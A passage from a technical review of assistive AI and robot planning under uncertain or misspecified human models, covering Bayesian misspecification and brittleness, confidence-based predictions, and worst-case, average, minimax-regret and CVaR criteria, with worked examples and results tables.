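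In a grid with strongly repellent areas, the belief assistant did significantly better than the best moves for the task when $\alpha$ was 0.3 or less. It matched an assistant that knew the user's real parameters. When Dieckow and Murena tested it with a user who moved at random, it did about as well as the best moves for the task. They take this as a sign of robustness to a wrong model, but random movement is a fairly mild error because it has no consistent pattern for the assistant to misread.

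Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, tested a robot that learns how likely a person is to comply. Participants steered the robot across a simulated frozen lake with hidden slippery squares, and the robot could carry out a command, block it or override it. Neither the person nor the robot saw the lake accurately. The robot represented the chance of compliance with beta distributions, which are updated by counting acceptances and refusals. With a uniform prior, three acceptances and one refusal give an average estimate of 4/6. In studies with 30 and 28 participants, the adaptive robot improved the teams' performance and people trusted it more.

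### Goals and biases that are both unknown

De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, study an adviser that helps a new person without knowing their goal or biases in advance. In their model, the person first picks an action $a$ by a Boltzmann rule, using their own possibly mistaken estimates of each action's value, $\hat Q$. The person then compares $a$ with the adviser's suggestion, $\hat a$, and switches with probability $\sigma\big(\beta_2[\hat Q(\hat a)-\hat Q(a)]\big)$, where $\beta_2$ sets how reliably they choose the action they rate higher.

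In this model, people are more likely to follow advice that looks better to them. In the two-step example, someone who expects to toss a coin at the second state values right at 0 and left at 0.5. With $\beta_2=5$, they would accept the harmful first suggestion only 8% of the time.

The assistant plans with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures. Each simulation draws one goal and one set of biases from the assistant's belief about the person, then plays out the future with a person who has them. The assistant averages the simulations to get the value of each piece of advice, including the value of what the person's reaction will reveal.

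The experiments used two tasks, both with simulated people. In the first, each person chose which of 100 sights to visit on a day trip. About half of these people had an anchoring bias and refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. From the 18th interaction onwards, the assistant's advice led to significantly better trips than methods that learned the person's goal and then planned the trip themselves. From the 11th onwards, it also did significantly better than advice from two otherwise identical assistants, one of which assumed that everybody had the bias and the other that nobody did.

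In the second task, the person managed a stock of three products and was too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. People earned 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. An assistant that watched for ten steps and then took over earned 165.6, and one that took over knowing the true reward earned 187.6.

De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage to people's ability to reject bad advice. They acknowledge that this protection fails if a bias makes someone accept bad advice. Every simulated person followed the two-stage rule that the assistant assumed, so the experiments do not show what happens when that rule is wrong.

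### Types of users and generated behaviour

Planning over a full belief takes a lot of computation, so some systems simplify it. Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, prepare a policy for each of a range of user types before deployment. The assistant then estimates the user's type from their actions and uses the policy for the nearest type. Keeping a single estimate instead of a belief makes guarantees easier to prove, but the assistant cannot weigh an unlikely type against a likely one.

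The test was a game in which an assistant helps a user collect two kinds of fruit on a 5 × 5 grid without bumping into the user. A user's type was the value they placed on each fruit, from −1 to +1. Across 441 types, the adaptive assistants' worst results were much better than those of any fixed policy tested. The best fixed policies avoided both fruits and kept out of the user's way, so they didn't help users who wanted fruit. For some users, the estimated type stayed far from the real one because different values led to the same behaviour, but the adaptive assistants still did far better than the fixed policies for these users.

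Designers may also have no recordings from which to build a list of types. Generating behaviour by computer is circular, because how a sensible person acts depends on what the robot will do, which hasn't been planned yet. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) avoids this circularity by first solving the task as if the person could control the robot too. It then applies a Boltzmann rule to the values of the joint actions and keeps only the person's part of each joint action. This gives a random policy for the person under each possible goal, and the robot plans for the average over goals and behaviours.

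In the test task, a person and a robot had to repair two devices together, and the robot did not know which one the person wanted to fix first. The simulated people in the table were fairly erratic, with $\beta = 2$. Ten real people also played eight rounds with each of three robots.

| Human behaviour that the robot planned for | Success with simulated people | Success with real people |
|---|---|---|
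| One fixed policy per goal | 3% | Not tested |
| Only the best actions | 14% | 16% |
| Some mistakes (β = 3.3) | 79% | 81% |
| More mistakes (β = 2) | 87% | 75% |

People often forgot to pick up a spare part and had to go back for it. The robot that planned only for the best actions could not respond to this and got stuck. The other two recovered, although nobody had programmed them for this particular mistake. Allowing for a broad range of errors was enough for them to recover, and the exact value of $\beta$ mattered much less. Computing time rose from under two minutes for the narrow model to 38 and 108 minutes for the broader ones.

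### When the real person is outside the prior

Bayes's rule multiplies probabilities, so a person with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever they do. Suppose that two candidate models, $\hat h_1$ and $\hat h_2$, both differ from the real person $h$. After $n$ independent observations, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first has grown on average by

$$n\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,\hat h_2)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,\hat h_1)\big].$$

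The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of whichever model has the smaller KL divergence, even if both are poor. Under mild conditions, the belief concentrates on the closest model in the prior. This result is usually credited to a 1966 paper by Berk, which *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) describes as an early investigation of the problem. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a version for models that no finite list of parameters can describe.

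Suppose the designers of the two-step assistant are sure that people follow advice at least 60% of the time. They give the assistant a uniform prior on $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.9, but this person's $\alpha$ is 0.3.

1. For every $\alpha$ in the prior, always suggesting right beats 0.5, so the assistant suggests right.
2. The person refuses 70% of the time at the first state. The assistant explains this as well as it can by moving towards 0.6, the closest value it has. After 40 tasks its estimate is typically about 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.02.
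3. At 0.6 it expects a return of 0.56. The person actually gets 0.44, although they would get 0.5 alone.
4. Further refusals only make the assistant more certain of 0.6, so it never stops.

By then, the person's actions are typically about 3,000 times more probable under $\alpha=0.3$ than under $\alpha=0.6$, but the assistant never compares the two because 0.3 is not on its list. Its uncertainty shrinks anyway, so it doesn't reveal the error. De Peuter and Kaski saw the same pattern in the day-trip task, where the assistant's sample of possible goals could not cover the whole range. Late in the task, all the methods they tested had low uncertainty and high error.

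The closest model in KL divergence may also be wrong about the thing that matters. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give the example of fitting a normal distribution. With enough data, the belief settles on the right average and standard deviation, whatever the real distribution is. But the real chance of a value at least six standard deviations from the average can be as high as 1 in 36, 14 million times the chance under the normal distribution. They call this extreme case almost perverse, since a moderate amount of data would expose it. A distribution with a normal-looking middle and somewhat fatter tails is much harder to spot. If drivers' takeover times were distributed like that, an automated car that modeled them as normal would underestimate how often drivers are very late.

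### Small errors in the model

A model can also be almost right and still give a badly wrong answer, which Owhadi and colleagues call brittleness. In their main example, the task is to estimate the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation, 0.5. The first model has a parameter that moves the distribution smoothly from the low end to the high end, and it estimates the average as 0.5. The second model is the same, except that it makes values in a tiny interval around 0.5 a billion times less likely when the parameter is below 0.999.

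The two models give nearly the same probability to every event. But under the second, the observation is almost impossible unless the parameter is at least 0.999, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1. This is the reverse of Hong and colleagues' example, where the person had a spike of probability at the observed action.

The general theorem covers most standard models of continuous quantities. No matter how small the permitted changes to the model are or how much data there is, if the measurements are precise enough, some permitted change can push the answer to either end of its possible range.

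One objection is that a designer who writes the model in advance cannot put a hole around data that nobody has seen. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in this kind of sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so the objection would rule out the whole approach. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it does not make such holes more likely in practice. Owhadi and colleagues also accept that there are ways to measure robustness other than by worst cases for a fixed set of data.

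*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) responds to the brittleness results by proving that a small enough change in the prior or in the logarithm of the likelihood changes the belief at most in proportion. This is compatible with the brittleness results because they use a different measure of change. Making an observation a billion times less likely barely affects the overall distribution, but it changes the log-likelihood by about 21, which is large by the 2019 paper's measure. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) extends the guarantee for priors from small changes to changes of any size, under restrictions on the priors.

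These results do not help the assistant that ruled out 0.3. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) notes that the prior determines which parameter values the belief can ever include. The 2019 paper also finds that the belief becomes more sensitive to errors as it concentrates, and an assistant's belief concentrates as it learns.

Brittleness in the strict sense requires continuous observations, and Owhadi and colleagues find Bayesian methods robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. Many assistants see only responses such as "accept" or "reject", so holes and spikes don't affect them, but small errors in the model can still accumulate. Suppose the model overstates the probability of each response under one goal by a factor of up to 1.1 and understates it under a rival goal by the same factor. Each observation can then distort the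 odds between the goals by a factor of 1.21. After 20 observations the distortion can reach a factor of 45, enough to turn even odds into 98% confidence in the wrong goal. The distortion grows this large only if the errors favor the same goal every time, as they would with a systematic bias.

### Slower updates, wider priors and richer models

A tempered posterior slows this build-up by raising each likelihood to a power $w$ between 0 and 1:

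$$p_{t+1}(\theta,\phi)\;\propto\;p_t(\theta,\phi)\;\hat h(a_t\mid s_t,a^R_t;\theta,\phi)^{\,w}.$$

With $w=0.5$, forty observations count as twenty, and the distortion in the last example falls from 45 to 6.7. The statistician Peter Grünwald argues for choosing $w$ by how well the resulting beliefs would have predicted each new observation. In his regression examples, ordinary updating kept favouring needlessly complicated models when the amount of noise varied between data points, and a smaller $w$ corrected this.

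Tempering would not correct the assistant's estimate in the two-step example. The power changes how quickly the belief concentrates but not which model is closest, so the estimate still ends up at 0.6. Tempering would also make an assistant with a correct model learn more slowly.

A wider prior works better here. With a uniform prior on $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, refusals in the first two tasks are enough to make the assistant suggest left. Even a very small probability helps. If the designers keep the original prior but reserve 1% for $\alpha=0.3$, the assistant typically stops giving harmful advice after about 15 tasks. Owhadi and colleagues use a similar change to show how fragile Bayesian conclusions are, since an arbitrarily small addition to the prior can reverse the long-run answer. For designers, it is a cheap form of insurance. (It can also go wrong. Someone with $\alpha=0.9$ refuses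 twice in a row 1% of the time, and an assistant that then switches to left learns nothing more about them.)

Considering a wider range of values for $\alpha$ does not help if the model has the wrong form. The person in the earlier example follows the first suggestion with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The constant $\alpha$ closest to their behaviour is about 0.69, so an assistant that considers every value from 0 to 1 comes to expect a return of 0.63 and continues, although the person gets only 0.14.

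Giving each state its own $\alpha$ solves this, because the assistant then learns both numbers and suggests left. But it also gives the assistant more to learn. With a separate uniform prior for each state, the average return of always suggesting right starts at exactly 0.5, compared with 0.58 when one uniform $\alpha$ covers both, so the assistant has no reason to prefer right. If it picks left, it learns nothing. Owhadi and colleagues suspect that robust inference may need coarser models, because more detail gives errors more ways to affect the answer.

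They also mention a simple check outside the Bayesian update, which is to generate simulated data from the fitted model and compare it with the real data. An assistant that has settled on $\alpha=0.6$ should expect the person to follow about 24 of 40 first suggestions. A person with $\alpha=0.3$ follows about 12. Under the fitted model, the probability of a number that low is about 1 in 8,000, so the check would reveal a mistake that doesn't show in the assistant's belief.

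### The rationality coefficient as confidence in the model

Another remedy builds a similar check into the update. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, interpret the rationality coefficient $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its model. If the model predicts a person's movements poorly, the robot infers a low $\beta$ and spreads its predictions over a wider range of movements.

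The robot is a small quadcopter that shares a room with a walking person. It is given the person's intended destination, but no information about a coffee spill on the floor that the person will avoid. A robot with a fixed high $\beta$ keeps predicting a straight path as the person steps around the spill. The confidence-based robot assigns probabilities to about ten values of $\beta$ and updates them each time the person moves. It then looks for a path on which the predicted chance of a collision stays below 1%. Between updates, it moves the probabilities slightly closer to equal, so old observations gradually lose weight and confidence can recover once the person has passed the spill.

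How quickly the robot's belief about $\beta$ changes depends on its initial confidence. Suppose a person can walk straight on or make a detour, and the detour is worth 1 less under the model. The probability of the detour is 4.7% with $\beta=3$ and 50% with $\beta=0$. A robot that starts with equal belief in the two values is 91% sure of $\beta=0$ after one detour. If it starts with 90% belief in $\beta=3$, it is only 54% sure of $\beta=0$ after one detour and 93% sure after two.

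The robot arm of Bobu and colleagues, which estimates $\beta$ together with the goal, applies the same idea to what the person wants. When its estimate of $\beta$ is near zero, it treats each push as about equally likely under every goal, so the pushes barely change its estimate of the goal. In the cup example, the robot can avoid inferring the wrong goal from the pushes, but it also does not learn to keep the cup near the table.

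### How long it takes to notice

A robot with low confidence in its model of a person acts cautiously, but it needs evidence before its confidence falls. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculate how long this takes. They treat the robot's belief as part of the state of a system controlled by the person's movements, and find the shortest sequence of movements that brings the belief to a chosen target.

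In the paper's example, a robot in a bookshop assumes that a person is walking to the door. It considers only $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$, gives them equal probability at first, and counts the model as failed when the probability of $\beta=0$ reaches 90%. Even if the person moves in the most revealing way, reaching that threshold takes 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where they start. The robot observes them about every 0.45 seconds, so it needs two to six observations. At the walking speed in the example, the person covers 0.5 to 1.6 metres in that time.

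Detection is fastest in open space near the door, where the person can walk away from it. In a cramped corner, every path that avoids the furniture might lead to the door, so even the most revealing movement provides little evidence. Detection also takes longer if the robot starts out confident in its model. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore recommend that robots be more careful around people in tight spaces. These detection times are lower limits, and someone whose route resembles the predicted one could remain undetected for much longer.

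The same method also gave the longest time a robot might need to identify a person's goal when its model is roughly right. In simulations, an automated car turned left while an oncoming driver might turn or go straight. One planner guarded against both possibilities throughout, while the others did so for a limited time and then committed to the more likely one.

| How long the car guards against both | Average distance left to its own goal | Average smallest gap between the cars |
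|---|---|---|
| The whole manoeuvre | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| 0.33 seconds, chosen by rule of thumb | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| The longest calculated learning time | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |

The last two rows are for a car that started with equal belief in the two goals. A negative gap means the cars overlapped. When the car started with a belief biased towards the wrong goal, the average gap was −1.55 metres with the rule of thumb and 0.54 metres with the calculated time. But the calculation assumes the model gives every action the driver takes a probability of at least 27% for their real goal. A driver who doesn't fit the model could keep the car uncertain for longer or lead it to infer the wrong goal.

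### An erratic person or a wrong model

A low $\beta$ lets the robot detect that something is wrong but not identify the cause. Fisac and colleagues say explicitly that they use $\beta$ to measure how well the model predicts the person's actions, not how rational the person is. $\beta$ can fall close to zero whether someone is wandering at random or walking purposefully to an exit missing from the robot's map.

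The robot should treat these two people differently. Wide predictions are the best it can do for the wanderer, however long it watches. They are needlessly vague for the person heading to the exit, because the robot could predict that person almost perfectly if someone added the exit to the map. The distinction matters even more when an assistant gives advice. If it attributes refusals to carelessness, it may repeat itself or overrule the person when it should be asking what it has missed.

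Repeated choices can help the robot distinguish a person who acts at random from one whose goal it doesn't know. A person who chooses between two directions by tossing a coin has a 1 in 512 chance of going the same way ten times in a row in the same situation, while someone with a stable goal would go the same way every time. If $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$ are the robot's only options, it may judge both people equally irrational, so it has to compare the person's choices with each other as well as with its model. But many tasks never put a person in the same situation ten times, and a person's goal may change between occasions.

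## Worst case, average or regret: choosing what to optimise

Robust and Bayesian assistants can recommend opposite things on the same evidence, so designers first have to decide what the assistant should optimise.

### Three criteria on one example

In the two-step example, the person gets 0.5 without the assistant, and the same if the assistant suggests left first. If the assistant always suggests right, the person gets $V(\alpha)=0.5(1-\alpha)+\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the adherence level. Suppose the assistant knows only that $\alpha$ is between 0.4 and 0.9 and is the same at both states.

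1. The worst-case criterion ranks plans by their lowest return. For always suggesting right, this is $V(0.4)=0.46$. Suggesting left gives 0.5, so the assistant suggests left.
2. The average criterion needs a prior. If every $\alpha$ in the range is equally likely, the average of $\alpha$ is 0.65 and the average of $\alpha^2$ is 0.443. Always suggesting right returns 0.5 − 0.325 + 0.443 = 0.618 on average, so the assistant suggests right.
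3. The minimax regret criterion compares each plan with the best plan for the person who is actually there, and picks the plan whose largest loss is smallest. If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, suggesting right loses $\alpha(0.5-\alpha)$, which is at most 0.04. If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, suggesting left loses $\alpha(\alpha-0.5)$, which can reach 0.36. The assistant suggests right.

| Advice | Lowest return | Average return | Largest regret |
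|---|---|---|---|
| Left first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Always right | 0.46 | 0.618 | 0.04 |

If the assistant may choose at random, each of the two cautious criteria is equivalent to averaging under its own least favourable prior. Villin and colleagues use this result to train agents for unknown partners. The worst-case assistant acts as if it were certain that $\alpha$ is 0.4. The minimax regret assistant suggests right 90% of the time, which lowers its largest regret to 0.036. Its least favourable prior gives $\alpha=0.4$ a probability of 0.9 and $\alpha=0.9$ a probability of 0.1. The economist Christopher Sims argued in 2001 that anyone who plans for the worst case should ask whether they find the implied prior believable.

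### Arguments about the worst case and the average

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the classic defence of worst-case reasoning in 1989. They proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions ranks options by maxmin expected utility,

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP,$$

where $f$ is an option, $u$ is the person's utility and $C$ is a set of priors. The condition that does most to produce caution is uncertainty aversion. If a person has no preference between two options, a random mixture of them must be at least as good as either.

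The robot facing two doors shows why this is appealing. It may have no preference between the doors but still prefer the guarantee it gets by tossing a coin to choose between them. Ordinary expected utility theory requires it to be indifferent between the coin toss and either door. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken this requirement so that the ranking of two options must stay the same only when both are mixed with the same sure outcome.

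The rule is ordinary averaging when $C$ contains a single prior, and the worst case over people when $C$ contains every prior on the range. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control into economics, argued for something in between. In their view, decision-makers know that their model is an approximation and want decisions that also work under other models that the data cannot easily rule out.

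Worst-case planning needs no prior, but its guarantee covers only people in the set. If designers believe that $\alpha$ is at least 0.55, always suggesting right appears to guarantee 0.53, but a person with $\alpha=0.4$ gets 0.46. Even for people in the set, worst-case planning can rule out useful help to avoid a small loss, as it does here. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1951 that maximising the worst-case return can make any amount of relevant evidence worthless. The robot with the two doors had this problem once its set included people who choose at random.

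Averaging uses everything the designers know, including how common each kind of person is. If the prior matches the population, it produces the largest total benefit. In the example, it works even with a fairly bad prior. If $\alpha$ is either 0.4 or 0.9, suggesting right is better on average unless the probability that $\alpha$ is 0.4 exceeds 0.9. But as Villin and colleagues point out, a plan that is best for one fixed prior is not guaranteed to do well under any other, and an assistant whose prior excludes the real person can become more confident in the wrong answer as it learns.

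### Minimax regret

Savage proposed minimax regret as an alternative. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) recommend it in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* for problems such as medical treatment, where patients respond differently and planning for the worst response gives most of them poor care. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) makes a similar case when the rewards are uncertain.

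Regret has a further advantage when the goal is uncertain. Suppose plan 1 earns 10 under goal A and 1 under goal B, while plan 2 earns 8 and 2. The worst-case criterion picks plan 2. If someone adds 10 to every reward total under goal B, it picks plan 1, although nobody's preferences have changed. A Boltzmann-rational person behaves identically before and after the addition, so the assistant can't learn the right zero point from behaviour. Minimax regret picks plan 1 both times. (It still depends on the relative scale of the two goals, and so does the average.)

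People whom no plan could help cause no regret, so they don't affect which plan is chosen. *ROTATE* (2025) trains agents to work with unfamiliar teammates by minimising the agents' largest regret across competent teammates. Regret also breaks ties between plans with the same worst case. In the earlier example, where two plans tied at the second state, silence has a regret of up to 0.9 and suggesting right has none.

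The best-known objection to minimising the largest regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision, as the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose $\alpha$ is either 0.4 or 0.9, and the assistant could also show a tutorial that returns 0.9 if $\alpha$ is 0.4 and 0 if it is 0.9. Measured against the best of the three options, the largest regret is 0.44 for always suggesting right, 0.40 for always suggesting left and 0.86 for always showing the tutorial. Adding the tutorial therefore makes an assistant that picks one option outright switch from right to left, even though it never shows the tutorial.

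Minimax regret is also not a compromise between the average and the worst case. If the penalty for the bad move at the second state were 2.5 instead of 1, always suggesting right would give an average return of 0.463 under the uniform prior, so an averaging assistant would suggest left. The largest regret would be 0.22 for suggesting right and 0.29 for suggesting left, so a minimax regret assistant would still suggest right. It treats a missed gain as seriously as a loss of the same size, even though its advice would lower the return of the person with $\alpha=0.4$ from 0.5 to 0.28.

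Minimax regret is harder to compute than an average over a fixed model. Rigter and colleagues give an exact solution for cases where the uncertainty is independent across states and actions. In other cases, their method may overestimate the regret because it allows the person to change partway through. In the two-step example with a cost of 1, the largest regret of always suggesting right is 0.04 if $\alpha$ is the same in every state and 0.09 if it can differ. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that finding the best single fixed plan for a finite list of possible models is NP-hard.

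### Between the average and the worst case

Several criteria have a setting that designers can adjust to make the assistant more or less cautious.

Erick Delage and Shie Mannor proposed a percentile guarantee. The planner accepts that the guarantee may fail for a share $\varepsilon$ of the people in its belief, and maximises what everyone else is sure to get:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big[V^{\pi}(\alpha)\ge y\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

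With the uniform prior and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the guarantee covers everyone with $\alpha$ of at least 0.45, and always suggesting right guarantees them 0.478. At $\varepsilon=0$ the guarantee is the worst case, as *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ it is the median, 0.598, which is close to the average here but may not be in other cases.

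The percentile guarantee does not account for how badly the excluded people do, and it is NP-hard to optimise in general. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an approximation by Delage and Mannor whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon N}$, where $N$ is the number of observations of the least-observed combination of state and action. In assistance, $N$ may be zero because people working alone never reach some of the states that advice leads to.

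Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the least favourable share $\lambda$ of the belief, so it includes the excluded people. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies it to uncertainty about the model. With $\lambda=0.5$, the planner averages over people with $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.65, for whom always suggesting right returns 0.518 on average. At $\lambda=1$, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero, it approaches the worst case.

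A third approach follows Hansen and Sargent. An adversary may replace the prior $p$ with any other prior $p'$, but pays a price $\kappa$ for each unit of KL divergence:

$$\min_{p'}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p'}\big[V^{\pi}(\alpha)\big]+\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

A very high penalty leaves the prior unchanged, and a penalty near zero gives the worst case. At $\kappa=0.1$, always suggesting right is worth 0.565.

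Designers can also state how much of their prior they distrust. If a share $\delta$ of it could be replaced by any other distribution, the lowest average return from always suggesting right is $(1-\delta)\times 0.618+\delta\times 0.46$.

| Criterion | Setting | Average | Worst case | Suggests right if the setting is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | Share of people the guarantee may miss, ε | 0.5 (median) | 0 | Above 0.20 |
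| CVaR over people | Share of people counted, λ | 1 | Near 0 | Above 0.38 |
| KL penalty | Price of changing the prior, κ | Very high | Near 0 | Above 0.016 |
| Partly distrusted prior | Share that may be wrong, δ | 0 | 1 | Below 0.75 |

Every objective except the percentile guarantee fits Gilboa and Schmeidler's idea of caution over many priors, although the KL version penalises priors for being far from the original one, while theirs excludes any prior outside a fixed set. CVaR, for example, is the lowest average under any prior that makes no kind of person more than $1/\lambda$ times as likely as the original prior does.

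Distributionally robust MDPs use a set of priors over transition probabilities. Grand-Clément explains that researchers usually assume independence between states and a new draw of the probabilities at every step. Only the average probabilities then matter, and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. But redrawing the probabilities changes the model of the person. If the assistant always suggests going right, a person who draws a new $\alpha$ from the uniform prior before each suggestion gets 0.598, compared with 0.618 for a person who keeps the same $\alpha$ and is therefore more likely to follow the second suggestion after following the first. With new draws, the assistant can distrust only 60% of its prior before it switches to left, compared with 75% for a single draw. A single draw fits stable traits better, but it generally makes the problem intractable, even with one known prior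 over two models.

All the figures so far average over luck for each person. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the total reward, which covers both bad luck and an unfavourable model. In the example, always suggesting right gives −1 about 10% of the time. With $\lambda=0.1$ the CVaR of the total reward is therefore −1, compared with 0.468 when only the uncertainty about $\alpha$ counts. The assistant would suggest right only for $\lambda$ above 0.76. That much caution makes sense for a decision a person faces once. If they face it every day, good and bad luck largely cancel out and their adherence matters more.

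### Never leaving the person worse off

Another standard is that nobody should get less than their unassisted return. This resembles objective rationality in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, which requires a choice to be at least as good as the alternative under every prior in the set. Subjective rationality requires only that the choice's lowest expected utility be at least as high as the alternative's. Compared with leaving the person alone, always suggesting right is objectively rational only if $\alpha$ is certain to be at least 0.5.

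Worst-case planning meets the no-harm standard in the two-step example because everyone there has the same unassisted return, but it can fail when those returns differ. Suppose the person might instead be an expert who goes right twice without help and earns 1. Suggesting left first and staying silent both guarantee 0.5 across the two kinds of people, so worst-case planning ranks them equally. But an expert with $\alpha=0.9$ who hears "left" gets 0.55 on average, which is 0.45 less than they would get working alone.

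An assistant that can stay out of the way can avoid harm by doing nothing, provided that its silence doesn't influence the person. A robot already holding one end of a table doesn't have this option. Helping without risking harm is harder, because the assistant has to compare the assisted and unassisted returns for each possible person. If it knows the person's habits and a lower bound on their adherence, it can help without risking harm by using the adherence-aware advice of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. They also show that if a person's habits already achieve the best possible return, advising the person to keep those habits preserves that return at every adherence level.

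Recordings of a person working alone are enough to estimate their unassisted return, but not whether advice would improve on it. After deployment, the unassisted return becomes hard to measure because people gain or lose skills and the assistant rarely sees them work alone. Designers could keep measuring it by withholding help on a few randomly chosen tasks where this is safe.

Some workflows record the baseline automatically. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, study experts who make their own judgement before they see the AI's. They want an AI adviser to add as much value as possible and, when it cannot add any, to leave the expert no worse off than working alone. The adviser therefore learns when to say nothing, which requires data on how accurate and confident the expert is and how often they accept advice that contradicts them.

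Wolczynski and colleagues also count the time an expert spends resolving a disagreement. In a simple version of their calculation, an adviser contradicts an expert on a yes-or-no question. The adviser is right with probability $r$, and the expert accepts the advice with probability 0.5 whether or not it is right. The time spent considering the advice counts as a loss of 0.05 of a correct answer. The expected gain is $0.5(2r-1)-0.05$, so speaking up is worthwhile only if $r$ is above 0.55. In simulations based on real data and human behaviour, their advisers added more value than the alternatives or, failing that, avoided making experts worse off. But the adviser decides whether to stay silent using estimates of $r$ and the chance of acceptance, so errors in those estimates can still lead to harm.

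### Matching the criterion to the problem

When people can undo mistakes, the choice of criterion matters less. Suppose someone who ignores the suggestion at the second state can go back and collect 0.45. Then always suggesting right returns at least 0.568 for every $\alpha$ in the range, so even the worst-case assistant suggests right. A coding assistant can reasonably aim for the best average if its edits are easy to revert, but it has more reason to plan for the worst case if it deletes files without a backup.

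An assistant that can learn about the person has more reason to optimise for the average or for regret than for the worst case. Suppose the person repeats the two-step task 100 times. The assistant suggests right in the first ten tasks, and continues only if the person follows the first suggestion in at least five of them. This strategy's largest total regret is about 1.7, compared with 4 for always suggesting right and 36 for always suggesting left. A worst-case planner would reject even this trial because someone with $\alpha=0.4$ would lose about 1.7 out of a total of 50.

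Sometimes designers must get every plan approved before deployment but can find out what kind of person they are dealing with just before choosing one. Lutz and colleagues study this situation using the example of a rescue team that prepares for several possible layouts of a disaster area. Across their benchmarks, going from one plan to two reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. In the two-step example, two plans eliminate regret if the assistant can find out whether $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

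Villin and colleagues recommend worst-case planning when results must not fall below a threshold, as with casualties in surgery, and minimax regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than the best achievable result. If either criterion ranks plans by each person's average return, it doesn't limit how often an individual has bad luck. A hospital that cares about rare disasters needs to account for them in the optimisation, for example by using CVaR on the total reward or a firm limit on the probability of disaster.

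How much weight a prior deserves depends on the quality of the data behind it. An assistant with records of thousands of similar people receiving the same kind of help can average over them with some confidence. If the designers have only a plausible range, minimax regret is a sensible default where modest harm is acceptable, and the no-harm standard is better where it isn't. Between these cases, designers can calculate how much of the prior would have to be wrong to change the advice. If the answer is 75%, as in the two-step example, more data about the prior is unlikely to be worth collecting, but at 5% even a small error in the prior could change the advice.

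## Experiments with assistants that hold the wrong human model

The most direct way to find out how much error an assistant can tolerate is to deliberately give it a wrong human model and measure how much worse it does. Hong and colleagues did this with simulated Lunar Lander pilots, and Dieckow and Murena with simulated users who ignored suggestions. In a simulation, researchers know the right model and can set the size of the error. Nobody knows the right model for real people, so studies with them can only compare assistants whose models are wrong in different ways.

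### Assistants matched with the wrong learner

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* tested six assumptions about people on six kinds of simulated people. Each of the task's four options pays 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise pays nothing. In each of 50 rounds, the person asks for an option and the robot decides which one they get. The person sees the payoff, but the robot sees only the requests. Always getting the best option would earn 40 on average, and choosing at random would earn 25.

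Five of the simulated people did not know the probabilities and learned by trial and error:

- The greedy learner asks for the option with the best results so far, except for a random choice 10% of the time.
- The win-stay learner repeats an option that has just paid and otherwise switches at random.
- The Thompson learner asks for each option as often as it is likely to be the best, given the results so far.
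- The optimistic learner favours options it knows little about, with some noise.
- The Gittins learner follows a rule that is optimal for an endless version of the task with discounting.

The sixth person knows the probabilities from the start and makes occasional random mistakes, which is the usual noisily optimal model. The researchers trained one robot for each kind of person and tested it with all six. For the five learners, the table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

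| Actual person | Robot assumes greedy | Win-stay | Thompson | Optimistic | Gittins | Noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Optimistic | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
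| Average | +0.81 | +0.47 | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.76 | −1.27 |

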